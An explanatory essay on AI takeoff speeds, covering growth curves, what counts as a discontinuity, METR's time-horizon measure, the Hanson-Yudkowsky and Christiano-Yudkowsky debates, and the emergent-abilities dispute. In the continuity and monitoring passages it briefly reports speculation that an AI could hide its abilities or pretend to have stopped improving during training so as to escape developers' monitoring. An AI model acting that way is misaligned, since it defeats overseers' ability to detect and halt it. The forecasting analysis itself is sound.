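# Discontinuities and thresholds in arguments about the speed of AI takeoff

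## Background: AI takeoff and the dispute over smooth trends

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run course of AI, describes it as the period in which AI's influence on the world goes from small to overwhelming. People who expect a takeoff disagree about how long it would last and how abruptly it would come. These two factors determine how much time anyone would have to notice and respond.

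Writers classify AI takeoffs by speed but use different labels. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. The wiki entry *AI takeoff* on LessWrong, a forum that has hosted much of the debate, uses "soft takeoff" for one that lasts years or decades, which overlaps with both Bostrom's slow and moderate categories. The slang term for a sudden takeoff is "FOOM".

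Takeoff can also be fast without being discontinuous. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. The post discusses a forecast that the researcher Tom Davidson wrote for the funder Open Philanthropy. Davidson measured takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. His model's median estimate was three years, which is very fast by historical standards but requires no break in any trend.

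### Capability measures and trend extrapolation

A capability measure is any number people use to track what AI systems can do. The most familiar is a benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of questions or tasks that a system gets right. These numbers are not capability itself. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of extra heat, while AI has no scale on which one more point always means the same amount of extra ability.

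Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to measurements of a capability over time and extending it into the future. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, treat it as one of the main forecasting methods, alongside expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. They are wary of it because leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, when the best systems score near the top and the benchmark can no longer measure further progress. They recommend monitoring that can detect discontinuities as well as extend trends.

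Extrapolating a trend requires assuming that the fitted curve has the right shape and that whatever produced the trend so far will continue to produce it. The dispute over takeoff involves both assumptions.

### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

The table below follows three imaginary quantities. Each starts at 100 and stands at 120 a year later.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
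|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 140 | 144 | 150 |
| 3 | 160 | 173 | 200 |
| 4 | 180 | 207 | 300 |
| 5 | 200 | 249 | 600 |
| 6 | 220 | 299 | no finite value |

Linear growth adds the same amount every year, here 20. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor every year, here 1.2, so the quantity doubles every 3.8 years. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate itself rises, here from 20% in the first year to 25%, 33%, 50% and 100% in the next four. The last column follows the formula 600/(6 − *t*), where *t* is the number of years elapsed. The first doubling takes three years, the second eighteen months, and the third nine months. Since each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into six years, and the formula reaches infinity at year 6. No real quantity reaches infinity, because some resource runs out first and the formula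 stops applying, but the acceleration before that point can be real.

The three differ in how their speed of growth depends on the level already reached. If *x* is the level, the linear quantity grows at a constant speed, d*x*/d*t* = 20. The exponential one grows at a speed proportional to its level, d*x*/d*t* ≈ 0.18*x*, so doubling the level doubles the speed. The hyperbolic one grows at a speed proportional to the square of its level, d*x*/d*t* = *x*²/600, so doubling the level quadruples the speed.

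The table bears on the takeoff dispute in two ways. First, the values in year 2 are 140, 144 and 150, so a forecaster with only the early data and measurement errors of a few percent could not tell which curve applied. Second, none of the columns contains a jump. The hyperbolic quantity rises from 600 at year 5 to 6,000 about eleven months later, but it passes through every value in between, so a forecaster who knows only that a curve is smooth can rule out little.

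Growth that depends on its own level usually comes from a feedback loop, in which the output of a process becomes an input to the same process. Bacteria are the standard example, since more cells lead to more divisions per hour, which produce more cells. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes the loop for AI. More capable AI supplies more research labour, which adds to the total research effort, which produces more capable AI. Any of these links may be weak. For example, if experiments need scarce computing power, a great deal of extra labour may add only a little to the total effort. Depending on how strong the links are, growth can be slower than exponential, exponential or hyperbolic.

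### The METR time horizon

The curve that people most often cite as evidence of smooth progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposes measuring an AI system's capability by its time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates an AI agent's time horizon. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. The agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The time horizon is the task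 length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A two-hour time horizon means that a system succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, and their chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Unlike most paid work, the tasks come with clear instructions and a success criterion that a computer can check.

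For models released between early 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted the time horizons much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving quickly and getting harder to measure. METR's time-horizon chart is among the most widely shared in the field. *Against the METR graph*, a critical article in Transformer, notes that the forecasting group AI Futures Project considers it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI, and that people who post it often mean to suggest that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

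### History of the dispute

The idea of a takeoff that feeds itself predates these measurements. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". He guessed that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human intellect, twice the money would probably buy an ultraintelligent one, a very large return on a modest increase in cost. He also remarked that a machine could improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. His argument gives a reason to expect improvement to continue past the human level, but he did not say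 how fast it would happen.

Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, debated the pace of AI takeoff in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects their blog posts. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to secretly use its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. He granted that such cycles of mutual improvement are real and contribute to growth, but said they usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history have had a large and lasting effect on world economic growth.

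Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team developed the computer mouse and a working hypertext system in the 1960s with this kind of self-improvement in mind. Engelbart's ideas spread widely, but his team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users rather than inside one team. Yudkowsky put more weight on what he called recursivity, or how quickly a competitor can turn its output back into resources for itself. He thought this was a large part of why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not.

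Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Hanson expected a gradual takeoff over decades or longer, like the Industrial Revolution, while Yudkowsky expected one lasting between a few hours and a few years, depending on the starting point. The post also describes a 2013 argument by Yudkowsky that bears on the second assumption behind any extrapolation. The density of transistors on a chip had been doubling about every year and a half, with human engineers doing the work. If minds a million times faster took over, they would get through a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and it would be odd to expect their next generation of chips to take another year and a half. The old trend depended on human thought at human speed, an input that had so far barely changed. The example shows that a trend can fail when such an input changes, but not that AI will change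 it so extremely or all at once.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the gradual view its best-known modern form. His *Takeoff speeds* (2018) defines takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows about 3% a year, which doubles it roughly every 25 years; doubling in four years would take growth of about 19% a year. Christiano expected a slow takeoff mainly because a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the technology itself, so it usually comes earlier, and a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would already be enormously useful. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he wrote that the disagreement is mostly about the period before powerful AI exists, when he expected weaker systems to have already radically transformed the world.

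A takeoff that counts as "slow" by Christiano's test can still be fast. Hyperbolic growth passes the test, even though a four-year doubling is followed by a two-year doubling, then a one-year doubling, and the formula reaches infinity one year after that. The test requires a visible intermediate stage, but a takeoff can pass it even if that stage is not comfortable.

Christiano and Yudkowsky debated this in a series of exchanges in 2021. Yudkowsky argued that progress can look gradual in hindsight, to someone who knows which quantity to plot, even if it did not look gradual at the time by the measures people cared about. He said world output might hardly change before a takeoff, because regulators can hold back useful products or because a capable AI might hide its abilities. He also doubted that the underlying progress would be smooth. He argued that no slightly worse nuclear bomb preceded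 the first one, and that the step from chimpanzees to humans suddenly brought many new abilities. Christiano answered that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is very good at it. He added that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas AI companies work directly on usefulness and would not leave an enormous, cheap improvement unused for long. Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, so the two disagreed less than the labels "slow takeoff" and "fast takeoff" suggest.

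Astral Codex Ten calls part of this exchange "reference class tennis", in which one side cites the Industrial Revolution, the other cites the atomic bomb, and each precedent suggests a different takeoff speed. This is a fair criticism of both sides, and a reason to examine how each precedent worked before drawing conclusions from it.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with an online supplement that answers readers' questions. One of its pages, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, begins with METR's curve and grants that someone could find it "comfortingly incremental". Yudkowsky and Soares respond with an analogy to nuclear fission. In a chain reaction, each free neutron leads, on average, to some number of further neutrons. Adding a little more uranium can raise that number smoothly from just below one, where the reaction dies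 away, to just above one, where it runs out of control. They call this a threshold effect, in which a small further change in a cause produces a large change in the outcome. They think AI will probably cross at least one such threshold, perhaps when AI systems can build smarter AI systems.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they do not know where the thresholds are or how close current systems are to them, and they say that the book's main argument would stand even if takeoff were slow. They care about thresholds because a society that waits for obvious danger may have little time left. A feedback loop in AI research is less remote than it was when Good wrote. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by METR that the AI company Anthropic is now making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI.

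This history leaves two questions open. The first is whether a smooth curve can contain a discontinuity, which depends on what "smooth" and "discontinuity" mean and on which quantity the curve tracks. The second is whether threshold arguments based on fission, chimpanzees or the feedback loop show that AI progress will speed up abruptly, or only that smooth progress so far doesn't rule it out.

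## What counts as a discontinuity

People in the takeoff debate use "discontinuity" to mean at least four different things. A mathematical break is a point where a function moves from one value to another without passing through the values in between. A jump is a single step that puts a measure far above what its past trend predicted. A change of rate is a lasting shift in how fast a measure grows, with no jump in its level. Some people also call an event discontinuous simply because it surprised observers at the time. An event can meet any one of these descriptions without meeting the others.

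### Mathematical breaks

The standard example of a mathematical discontinuity is the Heaviside step function, which equals 0 before time zero and 1 from then on. Kulveit (2022), in *Continuity Assumptions*, contrasts it with a very steep but continuous curve. One such curve is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−*t*/*w*)), which climbs from 10% to 90% of its height in about 4.4*w*. If *w* is one minute, the climb takes less than five minutes, and the curve and the step would look the same on a chart with one point per year.

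Almost every physical process is continuous, however fast it is. Heat, matter and signals travel at finite speeds, so a physical quantity needs some time to get from one value to another. Even the current in a lamp rises for a tiny fraction of a second after someone flips the switch. The exceptions are mostly quantities that people define by counting or by keeping records. For example, the longest time horizon METR has measured so far changes only when a better model sets a new record, so its graph has a mathematical discontinuity at each change. These jumps aren't evidence about takeoff, because a record would rise in jumps even if progress were completely predictable.

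Evidence could not settle whether AI capability is a continuous function of time in the mathematical sense, because any finite set of measurements taken at different times lies on some unbroken curve, however wildly the measurements vary. Issawiki's *Continuous takeoff* notes that "continuous" does not have its mathematical meaning in this debate, since a continuous function can describe even a hard takeoff. The useful disagreements are about jumps, changes of rate and surprise.

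### Measuring a departure from trend

Measuring a jump requires first deciding what the trend was. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, until a new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 equals a hundred years of progress at the old rate, but five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump substantial if it is at least ten years and large if at least a hundred.

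Because the calculation subtracts the elapsed time, it gives a jump of zero if a measure stands still for a century and then makes up the century's expected progress in a day. That day's change would look abrupt to anyone living through it, but it only returns the measure to its earlier trend.

A change of rate takes longer to recognise than a jump, because the first data point after the change looks like a jump. As a rule of thumb, AI Impacts' researchers keep the old trend after one surprisingly high point, but if the next point is also surprisingly high, they conclude that a faster period of growth has begun and compare the third point with the new rate. Land speed records show that a rate can change a great deal without a large jump. According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the record had recently been rising by 1.8 miles per hour each year, and shortly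 after the first jet-propelled car it began rising by 164 miles per hour each year. Yet no single record was more than ten years ahead of a straight line through the earlier ones.

### Three ways to leave a trend

Suppose a capability measure stands at 1 and has doubled every year since records began. In case A, a new system multiplies the measure by 32 overnight, after which it resumes doubling every year. In case B, the measure starts doubling every three months, with no overnight jump. In case C, it follows the hyperbola 2/(2 − *t*), where *t* is the time in years from now.

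| Months elapsed | Old trend | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 32 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 45 | 4 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 2 | 64 | 16 | 2 |
| 18 | 2.8 | 91 | 64 | 4 |
| 21 | 3.4 | 108 | 128 | 8 |
| 23 | 3.8 | 121 | 203 | 24 |
| 24 | 4 | 128 | 256 | no finite value |

Case A is a jump. A 32-fold increase is five doublings, so the new system brings five years of progress at once. The measure then grows at the same rate as before, staying five years ahead of the old trend. The formula is also mathematically discontinuous at month 0, though a real system would probably have passed through intermediate levels during training, whether or not anyone tested it then.

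AI Impacts counts a jump as substantial if it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. If a measure has been doubling every year, a 32-fold gain is only a five-year jump, and a ten-year jump would require a 1,024-fold gain. If the measure had been growing at 3% a year instead, the same 32-fold gain would be a jump of about 117 years. Measuring jumps in years of past progress therefore makes them look small in fields that already move fast, such as AI. The convention is fair for judging how far progress departed from a trend, but people coping with a 32-fold gain will not find it smaller because the field was already growing quickly.

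Case B is a change of rate. After a year the measure stands at 16 instead of 2, which is four years of progress in one. This puts it three years ahead of trend, although it never jumped. The lead grows by three years every year and passes case A's five-year lead after 20 months. Someone who takes one reading a year will see an apparent jump of three years at the first reading, while someone who takes monthly readings will see a gain of only three months on the old trend each time. In case A the jump is five years no matter how often anyone takes readings, so taking them more often is a practical way to tell the two cases apart.

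Case C contains no jump. It begins slightly below the old trend and meets it again at month 12, so the first annual reading shows no difference. The next doubling takes six months and the one after that takes three. A forecaster who thinks in exponentials would see what looks like repeated changes in the growth rate, but the whole case follows one hyperbola, and a forecaster who had that curve in mind would see no departure from it.

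Whether a jump counts as a discontinuity can depend on the trend it is measured against. Using the usual linear or exponential trends, AI Impacts found eleven jumps in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest class of warship between 1637 and 1876, each equal to between ten and a hundred years of progress on the past trend. Using a hyperbolic trend on the same data, it found no jumps of more than ten years.

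The three cases would also surprise people differently. Case A would astonish everyone except the new system's developers and whoever they had told. Case B would surprise people for a reading or two, until they adopted the new rate. Case C would mislead anyone who relied on annual readings, because the formula would already no longer hold by the second one.

### Christiano's doubling test

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff doesn't require fitting a trend. A takeoff is slow if there is a complete four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling. He adds that the same should hold for other lengths, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. The longer doubling must be complete before the shorter one because any year in which output doubles lies inside a four-year period in which output at least doubles, provided output isn't falling, so almost any growth path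 would pass a test that let the two intervals overlap. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* therefore counts only longer doublings that finish before the shorter one starts.

When the general form of the test uses the capability measure in place of world output, Case A fails because a doubling that takes no time has no slightly longer doubling before it. Case B barely passes because its three-month doubling follows a twelve-month doubling, which is exactly four times as long. Case C passes easily because each doubling takes exactly twice as long as the next. So a process whose formula reaches infinity within two years counts as slow, while a single five-year jump followed by ordinary growth counts as fast. This happens because the test detects acceleration that skips a stage and does not measure how long the whole takeoff lasts.

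The post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* considers a case in which AI can do anything people can, so world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI output grows from one to three times human output, taking the total from two units to four. Four years before AI output matches human output, it is about 1% of human output. If human output grows at 3% a year throughout, world output grows by roughly 6%, 11%, 24% and 53% in the four years before its first one-year doubling. It more than doubles over those four years, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition. But most of that growth comes in the fourth year, and people who waited for it would have little time before the next doubling. If AI output grew tenfold each year instead, world output would rise by only about a quarter in the four years before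 the one-year doubling, and the takeoff would count as fast.

Christiano's estimate of a roughly 30% chance of fast takeoff refers to this test. He gave perhaps 10 to 20% to the more extreme kind of scenario that Yudkowsky has in mind. He had chosen the factor of four to be roughly beyond any historical precedent, but AI Impacts found two apparent precedents in estimates of world output, both before 3000 BC. In the clearer one, output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, when it had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. Christiano accepted the correction, though he suspects that better data would make these early accelerations look more gradual.

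Neither label fits well if world output never doubles within a year. The researcher Matthew Barnett raises this possibility in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020), his collection of the competing definitions, and calls it "no takeoff". Someone who denies that Christiano's slow takeoff will happen may therefore expect a faster takeoff or none at all.

Yudkowsky rejected world output as the measure. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he said he expected growth to stay near 5% a year until a powerful AI killed everyone within seconds, with no period of explosive growth in between. His scenario fails the test, and so counts as fast, if an AI's conversion of the solar system counts as output; otherwise, the economic statistics end. The test is clear about economic growth, but someone who expects the economy to react late to AI has no reason to accept it as a test of AI progress.

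### "Slow" and "continuous" as names

The label "slow" has annoyed people on both sides. Christiano argued that a slower takeoff means AI has a larger effect on the world sooner, since weaker systems would transform it first. The post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that people therefore use "slow" for something that may be faster than "fast", and proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead. Yudkowsky thought Christiano's argument was misleading, because effects come sooner in a slow takeoff only if the date at which superintelligence becomes possible is the same in both cases. People who expect slow takeoffs usually put that date later, so they often expect large effects later than he does.

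The term "continuous takeoff" was meant to improve on earlier terms. Barnett (2019), in *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff*, uses it for a scenario in which powerful AI develops "roughly in line with what we would have expected by extrapolating from past progress". His example of fast but continuous progress is the generative adversarial network (GAN), a type of image generator. In 2014 GANs made poor black-and-white pictures of faces, and by late 2018 they made nearly photorealistic ones. Each paper made small improvements on the one before and used more computing power, and no project got far ahead of the others.

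Barnett treats staying on trend and having no runaway project as the same condition, but either can hold without the other. If a company published a discovery that let every laboratory improve tenfold in the same week, the trend would break but nobody would pull ahead. One company could also set every new record on schedule while its rivals fell further behind. Barnett does accept that a wide gap in power can exist without a discontinuity, and cites the advantage that European states gained from rifles that improved gradually. Smooth progress in the best system's performance is therefore only limited reassurance for people worried about one company or country dominating the rest.

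The name also invites the mathematical objection, which Barnett records, that a function can be continuous without being gradual. A stronger objection is that continuity has little to do with predictability. An S-curve is continuous, yet early measurements are a poor guide to where it will level off. Conversely, a function that rounds time down to the nearest whole year jumps every year but is easy to predict. Forecasters want to know whether future progress will resemble past progress, so some critics of the name prefer "historical" and "ahistorical", or "regular" and "irregular".

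Suppose, as a simple model, that all progress comes from separate insights, which arrive at random but at a constant average rate, and that a measure doubles in a typical year. If doubling takes a hundred insights, each adds about 0.7%, and the number arriving in a year will usually be within 10 or 20 of the average. If a single insight doubles the measure, about 37% of years will bring no progress and about 26% will bring two or more doublings. Progress comes in steps in both cases, so both graphs are discontinuous in the mathematical sense. Christiano's expectations are closer to the many small steps and Yudkowsky's to the few large ones, so "continuous" is a poor word for their disagreement, which is about the size of the steps.

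Whether a change is "in line with past progress" depends on which period of the past it is compared with. Technology advanced much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, so, as Barnett notes, someone extrapolating in 1800 without foreseeing the Industrial Revolution would have been badly wrong. A forecaster who looked at all of human history and saw a series of ever faster periods of growth might have expected another acceleration at some point.

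### Timescale and the observer

The Industrial Revolution took generations, but it looks almost vertical on a graph of the last ten thousand years. Even a continuous change looks abrupt when it is short compared with the gap between measurements or the span of the graph. Whether people call it a discontinuity therefore depends partly on how the graph is drawn.

Kulveit thinks the distinction between a steep stretch and a true break still matters in practice. If the change is continuous, there are intermediate systems, such as an AI that tries to deceive its developers but does it badly. The developers can study such a system, and they may get more than one attempt at making it safe. They can also pause training when they see the slope steepen.

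A commenter on the post described an extreme case in which someone invents a learning algorithm that goes from random behaviour to the level of a preschool child in 24 hours, and to superintelligence in the next 24. This is continuous by Kulveit's definition, but the commenter saw no practical difference between it and a discontinuity. Kulveit answered that developers with sensible monitoring could still stop the training at around the human level. Another commenter doubted this, since the system might pretend to have stopped improving.

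Kulveit's answer works only if somebody checks the system every few hours and has the authority to halt it. No speed of monitoring would help with a mathematical break, so the difference is real, but the intermediate stages help only an observer who is fast enough to use them. A third commenter said that continuity stops mattering when the change becomes faster than the observer can notice, decide and act.

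That cycle varies widely in length. An engineer watching a training run may need an hour, while a legislature may need two years to pass a law. In those two years, the measure grows 256-fold in case B, compared with fourfold on the old trend. The engineer would experience case B as gradual, but the legislature would be writing rules for systems that no longer had much in common with the ones it had debated. Because whether such a takeoff is abrupt depends on who is responding, it is more informative to give its duration alongside the time a particular institution needs to respond.

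The horizontal axis need not be calendar time, either. Kulveit observes that some apparent jumps in AI shrink when performance is plotted against the amount of learning a system has done. That graph is useful to a developer deciding when to pause training, but predicting how soon the world will change requires plotting against calendar time.

### Describing the past and predicting it

It is harder to establish whether an event surprised people than whether it broke a trend, because surprise depends on what people knew. Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, separates two questions he had found easy to confuse while working on AI Impacts' study of discontinuities: how a technology progressed, and how well a forecaster at the time would have predicted that progress. Both questions usually lead to the same calculation, but he gives three kinds of case in which they don't.

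Later data can show what the trend was. Steamships had been cutting the time it took to cross the Atlantic, and when aircraft arrived it was unclear whether this progress was linear or exponential. Later voyages showed that it was linear. At that rate, ships would have needed 500 years to match the first transatlantic flight. A forecaster at the time who assumed an exponential trend would have been off by far fewer years.

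Historians may also know things that nobody knew at the time. Korzekwa suggests it is plausible that no one person knew the state of both the American and the German weapons programmes when the first nuclear weapon exploded in 1945. Conversely, people at the time may know something that the trend line leaves out. The second transatlantic telegraph cable was so much better than the first that, by AI Impacts' method, it was nearly as large an advance as the first cable had been over sending letters by ship. But the first cable had worked extremely badly, and the second performed about as well as other good cables of its day. An engineer would have asked how soon someone would lay a normal cable rather than extend a line through two points.

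Even a large jump can be public knowledge years before it happens. Korzekwa uses bridges to illustrate what he means by a discontinuity. The record for the longest suspension span grew by an average of 3.8 metres a year between 1826 and 1929. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres, an increase that would have taken over a century at the old rate. Construction had begun in 1927, and anyone in New York could watch the bridge go up.

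Korzekwa chose to focus on description because, he argues, descriptions are easier to reuse and compare across technologies, and they don't require guessing what an imaginary forecaster would have believed. These are good reasons for someone building a collection of cases, but weaker ones for someone who wants to know whether AI could catch people off guard, since that question is about forecasters with incomplete information.

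The descriptive method also involves an imaginary forecaster. AI Impacts measures a jump by comparing each new point with a best guess at the trend so far, which amounts to simulating a rather naive person who looks only at the graph. Its researchers partly correct for this by calling a jump "robust" only when it clearly departs from a well-established trend, because a point far from the line shouldn't have surprised anyone much if the earlier data were sparse or erratic.

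Hindsight can remove jumps as well as create them. The warship data illustrate Yudkowsky's worry about progress that looks gradual only afterwards. A hyperbola fitted to the whole record leaves no substantial jumps, but a naval planner partway through the period had only half the data and no particular reason to choose that curve. A fair test of whether AI progress is predictable would require forecasters to write down their curve and the error they expect before the next results come in.

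## How the choice of measure creates or hides a jump

Forecasters have to decide what to measure before they can draw a curve. The same AI systems can improve steadily on one measure and abruptly on another, even when both measures are accurate.

### Success per step and success per task

Suppose a task has 100 steps, an AI system has the same chance *p* of success at every step, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. The chance of completing the task is then *p*^100.

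| Success per step | Errors per 1,000 steps | Success over 100 steps | Task length with 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 10 | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 1 | 90% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 99% | 6,931 steps |

Between the first row and the third, success per step rises by less than five percentage points, and someone who plots it might think that progress has nearly stopped. A plot of completed tasks shows the system going from almost useless to fairly reliable. Both plots are accurate, but the first column matters more to a person who checks every step, and the third to one who hands over the whole task.

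The last column uses a formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). The task length at which a system succeeds half the time is ln(0.5)/ln(*p*), where *p* is the success rate per step. This is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Exponential growth in METR's time horizon therefore requires only that the error rate fall by a constant factor each period. If the length starts at one step and doubles every period, success per step has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%, so gains on short tasks can shrink while the length of task a system can complete grows exponentially.

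The formula assumes that errors are independent, and real errors often aren't. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models almost always got the first turn right. A system with a constant 99% success rate per turn would stay above 50% for 68 turns, but the best model in this test fell below 50% within 15. Its errors became more common as it went on. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes of their own, except for models that reason at length before answering. Real systems can also notice and repair a mistake, which the formula rules out. The formula explains why small gains per step can matter so much, but it can't convert a benchmark score into a time horizon.

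### Ratings, odds and time horizons

Chess players and programs have Elo ratings based on their results. The gap between two ratings gives the odds that one player will beat the other, and every 400 points multiplies those odds by ten. A program that gains 50 points a year improves linearly in Elo, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a third every year. Its share of games won follows an S-curve. If it starts 400 points behind its opponent and we ignore draws, it wins 9% of games at first, 50% after eight years and 91% after sixteen.

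In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) criticises the claim, based on Elo ratings, that chess programs are improving "only" linearly. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, so the same record could also be described as exponential improvement. Ord doubts that there is always a fact about which scale is natural.

The size of a jump also depends on the scale. Suppose the program gains 400 Elo points overnight, which is eight years of progress at the old rate. An exponential trend in the odds also gives eight years, because it is the same trend in different units. But a forecaster who extends the last year's gain in the odds as a straight line will get 36 years.

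Ord also shows how a measure can go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Suppose a system's error rate falls in a straight line from 1% of steps to zero over ten years. The average number of steps between failures starts at 100 and reaches 200 after five years, 1,000 after nine years, 10,000 about five weeks before the end, and infinity at ten years. This is hyperbolic growth, but the system's reliability has only risen from 99% to 100%. Ord compares it to Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 mathematical description of a black hole, which had an infinity at the black hole's edge. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from the choice of coordinates.

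METR's time horizon is somewhat like time between failures. Ord argues that a system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in METR's test, however long they were. It might still be unable to keep learning from experience or to learn from a few examples, and another system might solve much harder problems. A curve on which the time horizon reaches infinity on some date is therefore not a forecast of unlimited intelligence by then.

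Taking logarithms turns exponential growth into linear growth, but it can't remove an infinity, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without bound also grows without bound. Only a scale with a ceiling, such as a percentage, can remove one. Similarly, a continuous conversion such as *p*^100 can make a curve much steeper but can't put a mathematical break in it. A pass mark can create a break, because a tiny improvement may move a system from fail to pass.

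### Emergent abilities

The best-known argument about measures in AI concerned "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper plotted the scores of models from five families against the computation used to train each model, in floating-point operations (FLOP). On eight tasks, scores stayed near the level of random guessing across a wide range of models and then rose well above it.

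On simple arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training computation, and Google's LaMDA models until about 10^23. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better. The two groups differ at least thirtyfold in computation, so these figures alone don't show how abrupt the rise was. Another test asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model failed it, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. Google's PaLM later passed with about eight times as much computation and without a change to that aspect of the design.

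Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict emergent abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. They also noted that a test that accepts only a perfect answer can hide gradual improvement. On six of the tasks, scores stayed flat while the models' loss, a continuous measure that falls as a model gives more probability to the correct text, was already improving. They thought strict scoring was at best part of the explanation, because abrupt rises also appeared on multiple-choice questions, and nobody could tell from the loss when the score would start to rise.

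Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that scoring could explain most of the apparent jumps in ability. In their mathematical model, the loss per token (a word or piece of a word) falls smoothly as language models get larger. The chance that a given token is right is e^(−loss). If all five tokens of an answer must be right, the chance of a correct answer is that number to the fifth power. The table below applies this to a case where each tenfold increase in size halves the loss.

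| Relative model size | Loss per token | One token right | Average wrong tokens out of five | All five right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 4.0 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 2.8 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 1.6 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 0.9 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.5 | 61% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily from the first row, but the chance of a perfect answer stays close to zero until the third. The smallest model would answer about one question in 3,000 correctly on average, so it would almost certainly score zero on a test with 100 questions.

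Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by having GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Performance on the longer answers rose sharply with model size when only a perfect answer counted, but smoothly when the researchers counted the wrong tokens in the same answers. They then generated many more test questions and found that even the smallest model got whole answers right more often than chance.

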